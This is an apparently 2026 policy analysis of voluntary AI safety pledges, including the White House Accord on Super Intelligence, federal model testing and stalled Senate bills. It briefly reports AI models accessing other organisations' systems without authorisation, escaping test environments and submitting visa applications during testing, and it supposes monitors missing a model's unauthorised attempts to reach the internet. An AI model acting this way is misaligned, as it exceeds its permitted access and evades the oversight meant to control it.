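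Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public "a false sense of security". He didn't argue that the companies' pledges made a law unnecessary, and he accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. Wiener answered that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". His next attempt, Senate Bill 53, became law a year later and requires companies to follow their own frameworks.

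In August 2025, while the legislature was considering that second bill, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with the state's requirements if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Under this proposal, a company could have met a legal duty in California by signing a voluntary agreement.

### The federal testing scheme of June 2026

By 2026 the main argument had moved to Washington. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. President Trump was due to sign a wider order on 21 May, but cancelled the ceremony because he feared the text would weaken America's lead over China. He signed an order without a ceremony on 2 June, according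 to O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026).

Under the order, federal agencies can examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to 30 days before release. Developers choose whether to take part, and the government has no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House cited the scheme's voluntary design to distinguish it from regulation. It said on social media that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", and that doing so would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

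Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and one of the Senate's leading supporters of compulsory rules, also welcomed it but complained that the administration was belatedly rebuilding something it had "hastily dismantled in its first year". Less than four months later, evidently dissatisfied with the voluntary scheme, he tried to pass a bill that would have made companies hand over new models at least 45 days before release.

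A voluntary scheme can still put pressure on companies. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, liked that companies could stay out, but told O'Brien that the order gave too much discretion to the director of the National Security Agency. The director leads the process for choosing which models qualify for review and which "trusted partners" get early access to them. Londoño worried that the government could use this power against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic, which was in a contract dispute with the Pentagon.

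Developers outside the scheme might also lose customers. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported in August that companies releasing their model weights were unsure whether they could submit a model. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval. Taking part may also be a burden, because the unpublished rules reportedly limited employees' access to their own company's model during the review. If so, taking part would be a signal that demands more of a company than most signatures do, though it would demand roughly as much of a careful company as of a careless one.

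### What six companies signed in September

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026, after a lunch for technology executives. According to Mascellino, Trump signed it along with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House has since listed Musk's company as SpaceX. Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch, but their companies didn't sign.

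The main text takes up one page. It begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and lists four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and are meant to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
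2. An internal team checks that these controls work as intended and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

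The verb is "should", which is usually closer to advice than to a promise. But the signatories also committed themselves to the four layers whether or not these become law, so a company that ignored them couldn't easily claim they were only a suggestion. The accord sets no penalties, originally had no timeline, and names no one outside the companies to enforce it.

The accord is stronger on verification than the Seoul commitments because every signatory is supposed to have an outside auditor. Under the Seoul commitments, a company can comply by explaining that no outsiders take part. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero for involving even internal auditors, so some companies may have to change how they work.

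The accord is weaker on what happens after a bad result. Suppose an auditor finds that a company's monitoring misses one in five attempts by a model to reach the internet without permission. The board committee should make sure the company fixes this, but the four layers include no deadline for the repair and no duty to stop using the model in the meantime. The Seoul commitments at least include a promise to halt. The accord's reports go to the board, and the public might never hear of them.

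An auditor who checks only whether controls are "operating as intended" could also miss means–ends decoupling, because controls can work as designed and still address the wrong danger.

The text's most specific wording is about hacking, and it describes something that had just happened. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases of its models accessing other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of models reaching beyond their test environments.

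The signatories of the 2026 text mention legislation once, writing that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or ..." The companies that made the 2023 White House commitments intended them to last until regulation replaced them, and the White House promised to "pursue bipartisan legislation" alongside them. The 2026 text describes a law only as a possibility and doesn't commit anyone to seeking one.

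### How the signers and officials described it

Trump called the accord "morally binding", which fits a pledge with no legal force. He also compared it to a constitution and called it "a form of protection", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. The comparison overstates the accord's force, since American courts enforce the Constitution against the people who run the government. Asked why anyone should trust the industry's leaders to regulate themselves, Trump said, "Because they're outstanding people." But he also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, so he may not have regarded the accord as complete.

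Amodei stressed to reporters that the accord was only "a start", Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Zuckerberg used the same words outside the White House and added that the whole industry could agree to the accord. A company that wants a law can use the phrase to mean that legislation should come next, while one that doesn't can use it to mean that the industry will make further pledges.

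David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done. Sacks did not say so, but neither his praise for the president nor his claim about the companies implies a role for Congress.

### What happened in Congress the same day

The idea for the accord came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, who sat next to each other at a state dinner the week before. Gold (2026) first reported this in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, and Politico confirmed it with five people familiar with the meeting. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the lunch, and Huang gathered support for it. Two of Politico's sources said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

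As Speaker, Johnson has great influence over which bills the House votes on. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that he pushed back on calls for regulation after the lunch, promising "steady hands at the wheel" and further deliberation, but no bill. He praised a "statement of principles" on behalf of the industry, with "robust internal controls and layers of internal and external review", but did not describe the law he would like. This is a very direct example of an official using a pledge as a reason to wait.

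In the Senate, Warner's proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set standards that the government could enforce. Developers would have had to put safety plans in place, give the board early access to new models, and report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security.

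Warner asked for unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects, as *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) explains. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, and none of the reasons Roll Call reports depends on the accord. He said that the bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standards to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws", talked about the race with China and warned against legislating hastily.

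Cruz had been working with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, on his own bill about catastrophic risks. Hours before the lunch, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill and that the committee would take no action before the November election. Cruz said he was frustrated that the two parties hadn't agreed on a text.

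### Whether the accord stopped a law

The senators' talks on the bill had stalled before any company signed the pledge, so the signing did not cause the deadlock. The prospect of a pledge could still have contributed, because Zuckerberg had been discussing principles since the previous week, and a senator who knew that a pledge was coming might have felt less need to compromise. But nobody has reported this, and the disputes over state laws and over who should hold the power are enough to explain the deadlock.

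The failure of Warner's bill is even weaker evidence. Cruz's objection alone was enough to stop it. He had favoured overriding state AI laws for about two years, so he would very likely have objected even if the executives had not attended.

Johnson used the pledge in his argument, but he might have argued much the same without it, since politicians who already oppose a law will use whatever arguments are available. To show that the accord changed the outcome, one would need to find someone who changed position because of it, such as a senator who supported compulsory audits in early September and dropped that support in October because companies had promised to hire auditors anyway.

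The accord also could not have done much to prevent a law in the short term, because one was already unlikely to pass. If Congress had, for example, a 5% chance of passing a safety law before the election without the accord, the accord could have lowered that chance by at most 5 percentage points. Its effect could be larger in a later session, when legislators must choose between the existing pledge and a new law.

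The threat of a law may also have led to the accord. Basu describes it as Washington's response to an alarming run of AI safety failures, and Roll Call reports that individual senators of both parties acknowledged growing concern. Companies that feared a law had a reason to offer something first. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, such companies offer only as much as they need to, so a one-page text with no penalties is about what one would expect when Congress is deadlocked.

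That model also assumes that campaigners stop when they have been offered enough, but Warner said two days after the signing that he would keep pushing his bill.

### Pledges as an argument for binding rules

Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who supported regulation and co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked on the Senate floor that day whether anyone trusted "companies that are rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" to regulate themselves when they could be maximising profit for shareholders. His argument was about incentives, so it doesn't require evidence that any particular company has broken its word. It applies equally to companies whose executives are sincere, since they too will face investors who want revenue.

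Andy Kim, a Democrat from New Jersey, mentioned the recent incidents and the steps some companies had taken in response. He thought Warner's bill could be part of a comprehensive approach. Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, came closer to treating a pledge as a draft of a law. He wanted the government to convene the industry, find out which "self-imposed regs" it could operate within, and perhaps turn them into a certification like the international standards for quality management. If Congress did that, companies would have a large say in what the law said, much as they had in California.

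Twenty organisations had made this case most fully two weeks earlier, in a letter to the Senate's leaders on 16 September. They included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, Public Citizen and the Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm. Five individuals also signed, including Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member. The signatories credited companies for voluntary agreements that let outsiders see more of their work, and called recent commitments "a step forward". But they added that these agreements are "ultimately only voluntary" and reach only as far as the companies allow.

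The signers asked for three things:

- The government, and not the companies, should set binding safety standards.
- Independent audits of AI models and their development should be compulsory.
- Federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

The accord met part of the letter's second request. Six companies voluntarily promised independent audits, thirteen days after the letter asked for compulsory ones. Nothing shows that the companies were responding to the letter. Both sides had accepted that outsiders should check the companies' controls, but they still disagreed about who would set the standard and what would happen to a company that failed.

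The third request helps explain why pledges may matter less in Congress than either side suggests. Cruz wanted a federal law that dealt with the differing state rules, while the letter's signers didn't want Congress to replace strong state laws with a weaker federal one. They could have had that disagreement even if no AI company had ever signed a pledge. Warner told the Senate that he hadn't met a member of either party who thought Congress shouldn't act, and at least one Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, publicly supported mandatory testing before release. Even if nearly every senator wanted some law, they could still fail to agree on one.

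The record of AI pledges is mixed, and the chemical industry's programme seems to have prevented accidents, so the letter's weakest claim is that experience has proved "time and again" that technology companies can't set their own safety rules. A better argument is that outsiders can't tell which companies are keeping their commitments, a problem the letter also raises. That gives legislators a reason to want a way to check, even if they believe some companies comply.

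The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* takes a position between the two camps. It accepts voluntary rules as a stage on the way to law but warns that keeping them indefinitely could produce "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability". The accord's line about possible codification does not prevent this, because it sets no date for a law and names no event that would trigger one.

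### From the signing to the first deadlines

After the signing, the administration assigned officials to follow up. On 4 October, Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its first action came after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026).

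By the middle of the month, the task force had adopted a charter and told companies to report incidents. It warned, "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Only two weeks earlier, Sacks had praised the companies for accepting responsibility. A pledge can give officials a standard to hold companies to, even without a new law.

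On 3 December the task force met the six signatories, which agreed to dates for carrying out the accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments. The table adds what an outsider could look for.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What an outsider could look for |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | An announcement, though a company could rename an existing team |
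| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name and terms of work, if the company gives them |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap itself |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Very little, unless the company publishes the standards |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of directors meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord | A statement that the committee has met |

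The dates make the accord easier to check. As the accord stood in September, a company could have said for years that it was working on its audit, but from January an outsider can ask who the auditor is. The Seoul deadline suggests that dates can affect what companies do, although it carried no penalty and some signatories missed it by more than a year.

Some commitments are worded more firmly than others in the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies agreed to hire an auditor, but they "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the end of January, so a company whose committee hasn't met by then can say that it tried.

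The auditors have no deadline to finish their work. A company could meet its commitment by signing a contract on 31 December, then receive the first report a year later, after releasing several more models. The companies also have until the end of January to set minimum standards for their controls, so an auditor who started on time would have no agreed standard to audit against for a month.

The commitments remain voluntary, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord "nonbinding". None of the deadlines had passed by 6 December. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which was already investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, helps lead the task force. He can't fine a company for failing to hire an auditor under the accord, but the agency could treat it as deception if a company falsely told its customers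 that it had hired one.
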